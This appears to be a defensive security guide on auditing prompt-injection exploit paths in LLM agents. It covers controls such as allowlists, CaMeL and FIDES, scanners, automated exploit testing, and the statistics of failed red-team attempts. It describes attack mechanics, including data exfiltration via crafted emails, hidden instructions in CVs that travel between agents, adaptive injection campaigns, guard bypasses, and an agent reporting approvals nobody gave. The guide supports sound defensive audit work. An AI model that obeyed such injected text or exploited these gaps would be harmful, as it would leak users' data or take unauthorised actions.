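
| Attribute | What to record | Refund tool | Image in a Copilot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Whose authority the operation uses | The shop's payment key | The employee's access to the data, and the browser's connection |
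| Scope | Everything that authority permits through this sink | Any order, any amount | Any data in the prompt |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect, and how quickly | Sometimes, if the shop can recover the money | No |
| Reach | Who and what one call can affect, and how often it can run | One order per call, with no limit on calls | Anyone whose data is in the prompt |
| Who sees the effect | Who would notice, and when | The shop's accountants, perhaps weeks later | The employee, as a broken image |

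The credential and the scope need separate entries because a tool may expose only part of what its credential permits. If the refund tool always took the order number from the customer's logged-in session, its credential would still work for every order, but the model could not choose another customer's order. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) makes a similar point about applications that serve several companies. If a tool takes the company's name as a parameter, anyone who can influence the model's reply may be able to select another company.

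Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects, not on whether the program has an undo function. Deleting a sent email from the outbox does not remove it from the recipient's inbox. A wrong database entry may be easy to correct within a minute but much harder once other programs have copied it.

The people harmed by an effect may not be able to see it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* covers ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A crafted email could make the agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker's web address. The request came from the service's computers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on their company's machines. To claim that "the security team would notice" for such a sink, an auditor would need to confirm that the traffic passes somewhere the team can monitor.

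## Searching for counter-controls

An auditor who suspects a path from an outsider's text to a privileged sink next tries to refute it. A path works only if every link holds, so refuting one link is enough. The evidence is often in a file that the auditor had no reason to open while tracing the text. For example, the shop's payment service might reject every refund that a member of staff hasn't entered by hand. A customer's message then couldn't trigger a refund, but an auditor who read only the assistant's code would still think the `refund` function was dangerous.

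Developers also tend to respond to a reported path by naming something they believe blocks it, such as a filter. The filter may exist and still leave the path open, so the auditor has to examine a supposed control as critically as the path itself.

### Where to look

The search follows the text from the source to the sink and then moves outwards to the environment:

| Place | What to look for | Example that would close the refund path |
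|---|---|---|
| Source | Limits on who can write, or what | Customers pick a reason from a list and type nothing |
| Prompt assembly | Code that drops the text or reduces it to harmless values | The program inserts only the order's date |
| Model | Tools that the program withholds from the call | Calls that read customers' text have no `refund` tool |
| Between output and sink | Validation of the reply | The program discards every refund request in a reply |
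| Sink | Checks and fixed arguments inside the function | `refund` pays only for returns that the warehouse has logged |
| Environment | Credentials, network rules, settings of other services | The payment key cannot issue refunds |

A control near the source protects every sink downstream, but only from that source. One near the sink covers every source, including any missing from the inventory, but protects only that sink. The search is therefore worth finishing even after an early control seems sufficient.

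Any blocking control must come from the program, which chooses the tools it offers the model. Brauchler recommends "dynamic capability shifting", in which the program removes sensitive functions from a call whenever the prompt contains an outsider's data. The auditor should confirm that the code running the tools also rejects any tool missing from that call's list, because a model can output the name of a function it wasn't offered.

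### When a control blocks

A control blocks a path if it meets two conditions:

1. Every route from the source to the sink passes through it.
2. Everything it lets through is harmless at the sink.

Let R be the set of routes, P the set of values that the control c can let through, and H the set of values that would do harm at the sink. The conditions are then

c ∈ r for every r ∈ R, and P ∩ H = ∅.

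Neither condition depends on how an attacker words the text. Several controls can together meet the first condition if each route has at least one of them, but each control must meet the second condition on its own.

A similar idea, the reference monitor, dates from J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that checks every access to a protected resource. The program must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these three requirements to compare recent defences.

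In application code, these requirements lead to five checks. The following function appears to limit an agent to approved websites, but it could fail all five:

```
1  def fetch_page(url):
2      try:
3          if CHECK_HOSTS and host(url) not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
4              return "refused"
5      except ParseError:
6          log("could not read address")
7      return download(decode(url))
```

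The auditor searches for other calls to `download` to see whether every route passes through the check on line 3. An image loader or a retry routine may call `download` directly and skip the check. NCC Group warns of the same problem when developers add permission checks to each function separately, because forgetting one leaves that function open. It recommends that the surrounding code instead pass the user's session token with each call, so that the application's normal interface decides whether to allow the call. If a developer forgets the token, the call fails.

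**Is the check on in production?** Line 3 does nothing if `CHECK_HOSTS` is false. The repository may set it to true for tests, while the production server has a different value.

**Is it closed on failure?** If `host` can't parse the address, line 6 logs the problem and line 7 downloads the page anyway.

**Can the model change the control?** `ALLOWED_HOSTS` may come from a file that the agent can edit, and some tools have a parameter, such as `skip_check`, that the model can set.

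**Does it apply to the value finally used?** Line 7 decodes the address after the check, so the program may check one host and contact another. Redirects can cause the same problem inside `download`.

A repaired version would decode the address first, stop on any error, refuse redirects and take its list from a place the agent can't write to. It would still have to be the only way to reach `download`.

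### Controls that can block

| Control | Can it block? | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Yes | A permitted destination forwards data elsewhere |
| Typed schema | Yes, for numbers and fixed choices | A text field accepts any text |
| Parameterised query | Yes, for changes to the query's structure | The model chooses whose record to read |
| Narrow credential | Yes, for actions outside its scope | A broader credential is on the same machine |
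| Sandbox with limited network access | Yes, for effects outside the sandbox | Shared files, stored passwords, permitted hosts |
| Human approval | No, probabilistic | The person approves a harmful action |
| Injection classifier | No, probabilistic | The attacker finds wording that it misses |
| Instructions in the prompt | No, probabilistic | The model follows the attacker's text instead |
| The model's own refusals | No, probabilistic | Another wording or model gets a different response |

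An allowlist of destinations can stop data theft however the attacker words the request, because it doesn't examine the message. *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tests defences against such theft, identifies the drawback as blocked legitimate traffic to unlisted hosts. The list meets the second condition only if every destination on it is harmless, which was not the case in EchoLeak.

A list of forbidden values is harder to get right. Shi and colleagues report that a contributor tried to repair Markdownify's web tool by restricting it to web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the new filter had inherited known bypasses from another project. They examined 41 repaired flaws in MCP servers and found that four were still exploitable.

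Markdownify also had a typed schema, but it declared the address to be a string, which excludes numbers but allows any address. Brauchler recommends types that cannot contain an instruction, such as numbers, choices from a list and references to objects. A number still needs a suitable range, and even small permitted refunds can add up to a large loss if the tool has no limit on calls.

A parameterised query works when the developer writes the query and the model supplies only values. If the model writes the whole query, as in LangChain's database component, there is no fixed structure to protect. The model can also do harm with a valid value, such as another customer's number. NCC Group therefore advises developers not to let the model supply such arguments and to have the backend look up the user's identity instead.

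Narrow credentials are useful because another service enforces them. A database account with read-only access can't delete a record, even through a route the auditor never found. The auditor still has to look for other credentials the program could use. Giving the tool the user's own login is not enough if a stranger's text can trigger something the user is allowed to do, as in the invoice example.

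A sandbox limits what the sink can affect. If LangChain's calculator ran in a container with no network, no shared files and no passwords, a hostile question could still cause code to run, but the code could do little beyond using up processing time and returning a wrong answer. It could not reach the company's server unless it escaped the container. The auditor should analyze the returned answer separately, since the program may pass it to another sink. If the container has limited network access, the auditor should treat the list of permitted hosts like any other allowlist.

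### Controls that make success less likely

A program can reliably enforce human approval by blocking an action until someone presses a button. NCC Group says the button should not depend on the agent, which could otherwise report an approval that nobody gave. The person also needs an accurate description of the pending action to judge it. One of Brauchler's slides shows a person approving a friend request while the function waiting to run is `transfer_funds`. The program can avoid this mismatch by building the approval message from the actual tool call and its arguments instead of from the model's description.

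Even then, people can approve harmful actions, so approval fails the second condition. Narisetty and colleagues and the FIDES team at Microsoft both warn that frequent requests wear people down, but neither group measured how often this happens. Approval may work well for one large bank transfer a month and badly for fifty file edits an hour, but an auditor would need evidence from the application itself to judge how well it works there.

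An injection classifier estimates whether a text contains an attack. Even if it covers every route, is switched on and fails closed, it can let through a harmful text that it scores as safe. In tests that let attackers adapt their text to the defence, such as those in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), classifiers often stopped far fewer attacks than fixed test sets suggest. Brauchler therefore treats such filters as extra protection and tells designers not to use them as security boundaries.

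Using the prompt to tell the model to ignore commands in the data leaves the decision whether to obey them to the model, which is the component under attack. A refusal is the result of one such decision and, as with the OpenClaw flaws, doesn't show that anyone has fixed the code.

### A false closure

Scanners also search for counter-controls, and they can accept one too easily. Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. Consider this tool:

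```
1  @tool
2  def convert(filename):
3      if not isinstance(filename, str):
4          raise TypeError
5      subprocess.run("convert " + filename, shell=True)
```

The model supplies `filename`, and line 5 puts it in a shell command. Because the function is a tool, the finding starts at 0.90. The scanner then looks for sanitizers and multiplies the score by 0.20 if it sees one. Its list of sanitizers includes `isinstance()`, which tests a value's type. The result is

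0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms, so this one would disappear from the report.

Line 3 meets the first condition because every call passes through it. It fails the second completely because every attack on a shell command is also a string. The `isinstance()` check would be a good control if the tool expected a page number and line 3 required an integer. The published rule gives `isinstance()` the same factor as `shlex.quote()`, which does make a string safe as a single shell argument.

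The scanner has more than 20 other mechanisms for reducing false alarms, and some of them may also change the score. But the factor of 0.20 alone is enough to hide any finding, because it lowers even a starting score of 1 to 0.20. Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in its designers' benchmark, but that result doesn't help the auditor judge a finding that this rule removes. For each suppressed finding, the auditor has to read the check that lowered the score and list the values it accepts.

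### Separating untrusted text from control of tools

Some designs build the blocking control into the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the work between two models and an interpreter. Suppose a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The first model, the planner, sees only this request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program:

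```
1  rows    = query_database("job applicants")
2  summary = reader_model("Summarise this", rows)
3  send_slack(to="Julie", text=summary)
```

The planner writes all three lines before the interpreter fetches any rows. The second model, the reader, processes the rows in line 2 but has no tools. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV can change the summary but can't add a fourth line or replace Julie. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from, so a policy can stop private data from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

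Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

*The Framing Gap* applied the same split to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and recorded no thefts in 210 attempts. The agent still completed nine of ten tasks on clean pages. The paper calls this a friendly case because the plan never depended on what the page contained. It contrasts the split with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. The split keeps the reader from accessing the secret, so protecting the secret doesn't depend on whether the reader obeys the attacker.

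#### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual agent loop, in which a planner model chooses each tool after seeing earlier results. FIDES labels every piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the data, or have an isolated model process it.

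A policy engine checks each tool call before it runs. It can enforce two rules:

- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people allowed to read it.

Developers can relax the first rule for some arguments, such as the body of a message.

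Sometimes the planner needs a fact from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A policy may let the planner read a yes or no from a stranger's email and then create a calendar event. The stranger controls one bit of that decision, which is probably acceptable for a calendar but not for an automatic refund.

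Microsoft's researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After removing misjudged cases by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, both with policy checks off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Stopping every attack in these tests required the policy checks, so an auditor who finds FIDES-style variables in an application still has to confirm that the policy engine runs in production.

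The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, with simple averages in the last column:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner (the last two rows), which is the paper's headline figure. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of the unprotected agent in the first row. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic planner grew to 16 per cent. Some of the losses are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

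The perfect security score also depended on perfect labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. In a real application, the labels can only be as good as the inventory of sources. Narisetty and colleagues add that labelling fails open in FIDES's deployed form, so data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.

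#### What the designs leave open

Neither design stops an outsider from corrupting an answer. A hostile CV can still produce a misleading summary, and Julie may act on it. Both designs can also leak information indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, including one in which an attacker triggers an error. FIDES restricts direct copying of data, but someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer something from the agent's choices.

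Tasks that require untrusted text to determine the action are harder still. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the planner can't write the program in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the action open. CaMeL can require the user's approval for such an action, but this brings back the weaknesses of human approval.

The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the job-applicant task with three agents, each using CaMeL. The coordinating agent inserted the summary into a sentence and sent it to a notification agent. Although every agent followed its own plan correctly, the notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence, including the hidden instruction, as its user's request and added an email to an outside address.

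Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The strongest models completed only modestly fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues had already built an attack that got through CaMeL in each agent, although a reader could easily take the 0.2 per cent to mean that the path was closed.

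Other designs apply the check to existing agents or to weaker models. Progent, the defence from the compaction tests, can enforce rules on tool names and arguments without changes to the agent. By default, a language model writes the rules and can update them after seeing tool results, so an outsider's text may influence the control itself. Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this in tests with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the new attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under standard attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools, and they acknowledge that their single attack template may have been weak.

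*CapLite* (2026) presents a design for small models in which one component, the Mediator, checks the results of the others. The complete design finished only 25.6 per cent of ordinary tasks. When the developers removed the Mediator, that share rose by 5.6 points and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

Removing labels with Sightline, the estimator by Xu and colleagues, could recover some lost work, but a policy check that relies on such an estimate is no longer a blocking control.

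### The case for layered defences

Defenders of probabilistic controls can point to these drawbacks. A company may be unable to sell an agent that fails half its tasks, whereas a classifier or a warning in the prompt is cheap and prevents many losses. If an application receives n attacks, each with probability p of success, and each success costs L, the expected loss is npL. Reducing p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent prevents nine-tenths of that loss, even though the path remains open.

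Shi and colleagues provide some evidence for this argument. They added security warnings to tool descriptions and had GPT-4o reconsider each call before making it. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 56.61 to 0.04 per cent, and only one of 792 malicious prompts ever worked. With reconsideration but no warnings, the share was 2.19 per cent. Even a warning about the wrong type of flaw reduced it to 9.89 per cent when the model didn't reconsider, so part of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious.

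Combining layers of defence helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but wording that gets past one may well get past the other. Attackers can also try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The actual rates were lower, perhaps because some targets resisted every attempt, but most targets were still compromised within a hundred attempts.

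Layering such measures is a sound way to reduce losses, and NCC Group accepts them as a supplement. An auditor can record them next to the path, with any evidence of how often they fail, and use them to decide which repairs are most urgent. They don't close the path, but they may be the main protection against a misleading summary, because that harm can occur without a tool call for a policy to block.

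## Deciding whether an exploit path survives

The claim that a path is exploitable breaks down into six links, and the path works only if all six hold. The table states them for the path from a customer's question to the `refund` function in the online shop's assistant:

| Link | Evidence for it | A fact that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An outsider can write the source | Any customer can type a question | Only staff who handle refunds can open the chat |
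| 2. The text reaches the prompt | The program joins the question to the user message | The program drops the question before the call |
| 3. The text can change the output | The question is free text | The code accepts only a few harmless values |
| 4. The output reaches the sink's arguments or selects the sink | The program runs any `refund` call in the reply | The program displays replies and ignores tool calls |
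| 5. No control blocks the path | The code and the payment settings contain no blocking control | The payment key cannot issue refunds |
| 6. The effect exceeds the writer's authority | Customers cannot approve their own refunds | The tool pays only refunds that customers can already claim on the website |

Links three and five need a convention because neither is easy to establish by reading code. Link three holds if the prompt contains an outsider's free text, even if the model ignores that text in a test run, as it might ignore the display name in the restart bot. The link is unknown if the auditor can't see what the program inserts, or if so little of the outsider's text remains that it might not sway the reply.

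Link five is the claim that no control blocks the path, so the auditor has to check everywhere a control could be. If the auditor can't inspect the payment service's settings, the link is unknown, even when the application's own code contains no control. The link still counts as established if the only controls are probabilistic, such as a classifier or a warning in the prompt.

### Combining the links

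The auditor marks each link as established, refuted or unknown. Two marks combine by the following table, which comes from Kleene's three-valued logic:

| and | Established | Unknown | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established** | Established | Unknown | Refuted |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Refuted |
| **Refuted** | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

Repeating the step reduces six marks to one. If established counts as 1, unknown as ½ and refuted as 0, the result is

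V = min(L₁, L₂, …, L₆).

The path survives if V = 1, is unresolved if V = ½, and is closed if V = 0. The ½ only places "unknown" between the other two marks and is not a probability.

One refuted link is enough to rule out an exploit path, so starting with the link that is easiest to refute saves time. For the shop, checking the payment key's permissions may make it unnecessary to study the prompt. But if one of six links is still unknown, establishing the other five doesn't confirm the path.

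It is also possible for each link to hold for some text without any single text satisfying all six. Suppose the program sends questions of up to 20 characters to an agent with the `refund` tool, and longer questions to a model without tools. A long question can change the output and a short one can reach `refund`, but the attacker needs one question that does both. The claim to test is therefore

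there is a text x such that L₁(x) and L₂(x) and … and L₆(x),

which is stronger than six separate claims about six different texts. In practice the auditor judges each link only for text that got past the earlier ones. "Refund order 1042" has 17 characters, so the length limit probably doesn't save the shop.

### Three tools that run the same command

*Beyond Predefined Sinks*, an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, presents AgentSecGraph, a static analyser for agent code. It finds operations that might be dangerous, such as shell commands and file writes. Around each one it builds a small graph of the inputs that may reach the operation, any guard nearby and the kind of effect that could follow. Its motivating example is three tools that contain the same command call. In outline they look like this:

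```
1   @tool
2   def run_a(command):
3       run_shell(command)

4   @tool
5   def run_b(command):
6       command = "date"
7       run_shell(command)

8   @tool
9   def run_c(command):
10      if command not in ALLOWED:
11          return "refused"
12      run_shell(command)
```

A scanner that only looks for `run_shell` gives all three the same warning. Now suppose that the agent reads public web pages and that the shell runs under the company's account without a sandbox or any other control. A stranger who writes a web page is the outsider, and the marks are:

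| Link | `run_a` | `run_b` | `run_c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Page to model output | Established | Established | Established |
| 4. Output to sink | Established | Established, by selection only | Established |
| 5. No blocking control | Established | Established | Unknown |
| 6. Excess authority | Established | Refuted | Unknown |
| **Verdict** | **Survives** | **Closed** | **Unresolved** |

In `run_b`, a constant replaces the model's argument, and AgentSecGraph ends the dependency there. The model can still choose to call the tool, so link four holds. The path is closed because the stranger gains nothing by making the server print the date. If the command on line 6 restarted the server instead, the path would survive, because the stranger could influence when the restart happens. An auditor who relied on the dependency alone would close the path in both versions.

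Whether the exploit path through `run_c` survives depends on `ALLOWED`. If the list is fixed in the code and contains only `date` and `uptime`, and the server's uptime is already public, the path is closed. If the list includes a program that can start other programs, the check offers little protection. AgentSecGraph records the check with an edge called `may_guard`, which means someone should examine the check.

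Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much guards can differ. They wrote four guards for an agent's tool calls and counted how many of 33 working attack variants each one would admit on its own:

| Guard | Variants admitted |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Naive checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
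| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 |

A scanner could correctly report "guard present" for every row. The same team produced the variants and the guards, so the counts rank the four designs but don't predict how many attacks each would let through elsewhere.

### From candidate operations to vulnerabilities

AgentSecGraph's corpus has 67 open-source agent repositories with 37,542 source files. In about 51 minutes, the analyser found 23,866 candidate operations across 65 of the repositories. For 9,821 candidates (41.15 per cent) it found evidence that a recognised source may reach the operation, and for 3,075 (12.88 per cent) it found evidence of a guard. It recovered no privilege information for any candidate.

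Of the six links, the source evidence mostly supports link four within a tool's own code, and the guard evidence bears on link five. Link six was unknown every time. The analyser also exports counts for sources, dependencies and trust-boundary crossings, but all three are 9,821. The preprint treats them as one measurement, so an auditor can't use them as separate evidence for three links.

In a smaller test of nine cases, the graphs retained 41 of 45 pieces of reference information. The four they lost were all records that no guard had been confirmed. The graph can represent a guard that the analyser found, but it cannot represent a confirmed absence. If a graph shows no guard, link five therefore remains unknown until a person has searched for one.

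The project reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions to learn what such operations do in practice. Some tests replaced the dangerous function with a harmless stand-in that recorded its arguments. One behaviour was a confirmed vulnerability, one was pending disclosure, and 20 were guarded or otherwise constrained. Those 20 show that an input can reach a powerful operation without creating a vulnerability. But the preprint calls them non-vulnerabilities only under the tested conditions. An auditor would need to find a control that blocks each path, or refute another link in it, before closing it.

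The 22 cases weren't a random sample, so multiplying 9,821 by 1/22 doesn't give a sound estimate of some 450 vulnerabilities in the corpus. Reviewers chose cases they could tie to inspectable evidence, and a panel of five language models had influenced which candidates they looked at first. Even in a random sample of 22, finding one vulnerability would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 23 per cent.

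The two percentages for the whole corpus depend as much on the analyser as on the code. It traces Python through the program's syntax tree but uses a weaker, text-based method for TypeScript and JavaScript. It found source evidence for 84 per cent of file writes and 2 per cent of browser operations, perhaps only because file writes are easier to trace. It found guard evidence for 12.88 per cent overall, but the rest may still be guarded, since a sandbox or a narrow credential is usually outside the code that the analyser reads. The repositories are public projects selected for the study, so the figures don't describe agents in general.

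### Confirming a path by running it

Running the application tests several links at once, including controls that the auditor never noticed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, automated this for agents whose source code is available. Their system works in five steps:

1. It parses the code and configuration into a graph whose nodes are components such as tools, model interfaces and memory, and whose edges show calls, data flow and control flow.
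2. It attaches known types of weakness to the nodes, using public vulnerability databases and a model that reads the code, and records the agent's own defences as constraints.
3. It searches the graph for paths from an entry point to a dangerous operation and removes duplicates.
4. A language model writes a test input for each path and places it in a conversation of up to five turns.
5. The system runs the conversation against the agent, with its original defences in place, and checks the result against conditions that the researchers had set in advance.

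The preceding conversation matters because some operations become available only partway through a task. For example, an agent may have to read a project's documentation and write some code before it has any reason to run a test script. Lv and colleagues confirmed fewer flaws when they sent the test inputs without the preceding conversation.

Tests of five coding agents confirmed 44 flaws from 70 paths, or 62.86 per cent. Twelve of the flaws have CVE entries. Each agent took about 40 minutes to audit. Results ranged from 8 flaws on 19 paths in Aider to 12 on 12 in Goose, so the overall ratio is a poor forecast for any other agent.

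AgentLens reports only the paths it has confirmed, so most of the others drop out of its results. Some may be dead ends, while others may need a sixth turn or better wording. On a benchmark of 20 known OpenClaw flaws, AgentLens found 15. An auditor using such a tool should keep the unconfirmed paths and mark their links in the usual way.

Lv and colleagues also compared three tools on Langflow, a low-code program for building AI applications, and on Aider. AgentFuzz tries to trigger flaws by sending single prompts and mutating them. Agent Audit is the static scanner by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the number of flaws that manual inspection confirmed:

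| Application | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit did report findings, despite its zero. In Langflow, these included dummy keys in test files, which it flagged as real credentials. AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains in Aider. After Lv and colleagues excluded those outside normal use, AgentFuzz generated 30 opening messages, none of which reached a dangerous operation. The comparison somewhat favours AgentLens, since its own team did the checking and nobody has an independent list of the flaws in either program. Even so, AgentFuzz's failure on Aider didn't show that Aider was safe.

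#### What a successful run leaves open

A successful run proves that the exploit path worked in the test, but the tester may have supplied more of it than an outsider could. In one Aider case (CVE-2026-10177), a README written by the attacker gives the address of a cloud metadata service, which can hold a server's credentials. In the test conversation, the user also asks Aider to fetch that address. Aider asks for confirmation before it fetches an address but doesn't check where the address leads. The missing check is a real flaw, but to attribute the whole path to the README's author, an auditor would want a run in which the user makes an innocent request and the hostile text appears only in the README.

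Link six also needs separate evidence. In one MetaGPT case (CVE-2026-19059), the user supplies a file path outside the agent's workspace and the agent reads the file. If the user runs MetaGPT on her own laptop, she could have opened the file herself, so link six is refuted. If a company runs it on a shared server, the same request may expose other people's files. Lv and colleagues include direct requests and shared installations in their threat model, so they have reason to count the flaw, but an auditor's verdict depends on the deployment.

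### What failed attempts prove

Suppose an auditor makes n attempts on a path and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300 the bound is just under 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the path is 95 per cent certain to be safe.

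An attacker can also try more than once. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of failures:

| Failures observed | Upper bound on the rate | Chance that 100 attempts succeed at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
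| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

When all of an auditor's attempts fail, an attacker who makes the same number of attempts could still have a 95 per cent chance of success. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent for an attacker with 100 attempts, the auditor would need about 5,800 failures. Counting failures is therefore more useful for rare, expensive attacks than for attacks that a script can repeat all night.

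#### Are the attempts independent?

Three hundred test inputs are often variations on a dozen templates, and a model that resists one variation will probably resist its siblings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of inputs per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 inputs per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 attempts are worth about 88, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation where it matters.

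The problem is worse when a tester revises each attempt after seeing the last. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. If a tester sends 300 messages in one evolving campaign and fails, n is still 1, and the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95 per cent. Learning more requires another campaign started from scratch, ideally by a different tester.

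#### The bound covers one kind of attempt

The calculation applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using injections based mostly on real web pages. In their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. When a program revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent.

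Injections against GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.49 per cent of the time before revision and 65.23 per cent after. At the lower rate, an auditor who replayed 300 of the original injections would have had about a 23 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. The auditor could then have correctly reported an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate of fixed injections, even though the adaptive attack defeated the same agent on most tasks.

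Simple tests can fail to distinguish a weak guard from a strong one. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, single disguised attacks succeeded 15 per cent of the time against both the naive and the hardened argument checks. Campaigns of up to 25 attempts that also varied the arguments succeeded 85 per cent of the time against the naive checks and 31 per cent against the hardened ones. The checks were real code, but the model's obedience was simulated from assumptions.

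Human attackers also often fail many times before they succeed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest in adaptive prompt injection. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier averaged 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 for a second type of detector and 506 for a language model acting as judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the number of submissions varied enormously between teams. Still, a limit of 50 submissions would have made many of the successful teams look like failures.

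#### How much one failed campaign is worth

A failed attack is informative only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against an exploitable path. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. In an application audit, this could be a copy of the application with the safeguard thought to block the attack switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real application isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

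Suppose a campaign succeeds against an open path with probability q and never succeeds against a closed one. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the path is open = earlier odds × (1 − q).

AgentLens found 75 per cent of the known OpenClaw flaws. If q is 0.75 and the odds start even, one failed campaign leaves odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance, that the path is open. This is only an illustration, since AgentLens may never have tried some of the five paths it missed. A second failure would not necessarily divide the odds by four again. When Lv and colleagues repeated the Aider test generation five times, each run confirmed 7 or 8 flaws, which suggests that mostly the same flaws may be hard to trigger every time.

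An auditor can't do any of these calculations from a reported "0 per cent" alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that the near-zero results it examined from AI developers measured different things. OpenAI's result covered repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether 0 per cent means zero successes. An auditor should record how many attempts there were, how the tester chose them, whether later attempts used earlier results, and which model and settings they ran against.

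### Can an unreproduced path survive?

Under the verdict rule, a path can survive even if nobody has made it work, because failed attempts don't refute a link. Some security teams would object to that.

Their best argument concerns link five. Proving that no control exists requires a complete search, and people overlook things. A run under the original defences can reveal a misread setting or a check inside a library. Agent Audit's dummy keys show what can happen when nobody tests a finding, and AgentSecGraph's 20 guarded behaviours show how often an alarming operation is in fact constrained. Developers also have limited time and may stop reading reports after receiving many they can't reproduce.

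Link three is also open to challenge. Evidence that models in general follow injected text doesn't prove that this model will make this particular call. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded within 64 attempts on only 7.90 per cent of tasks that required a change to the application's state.

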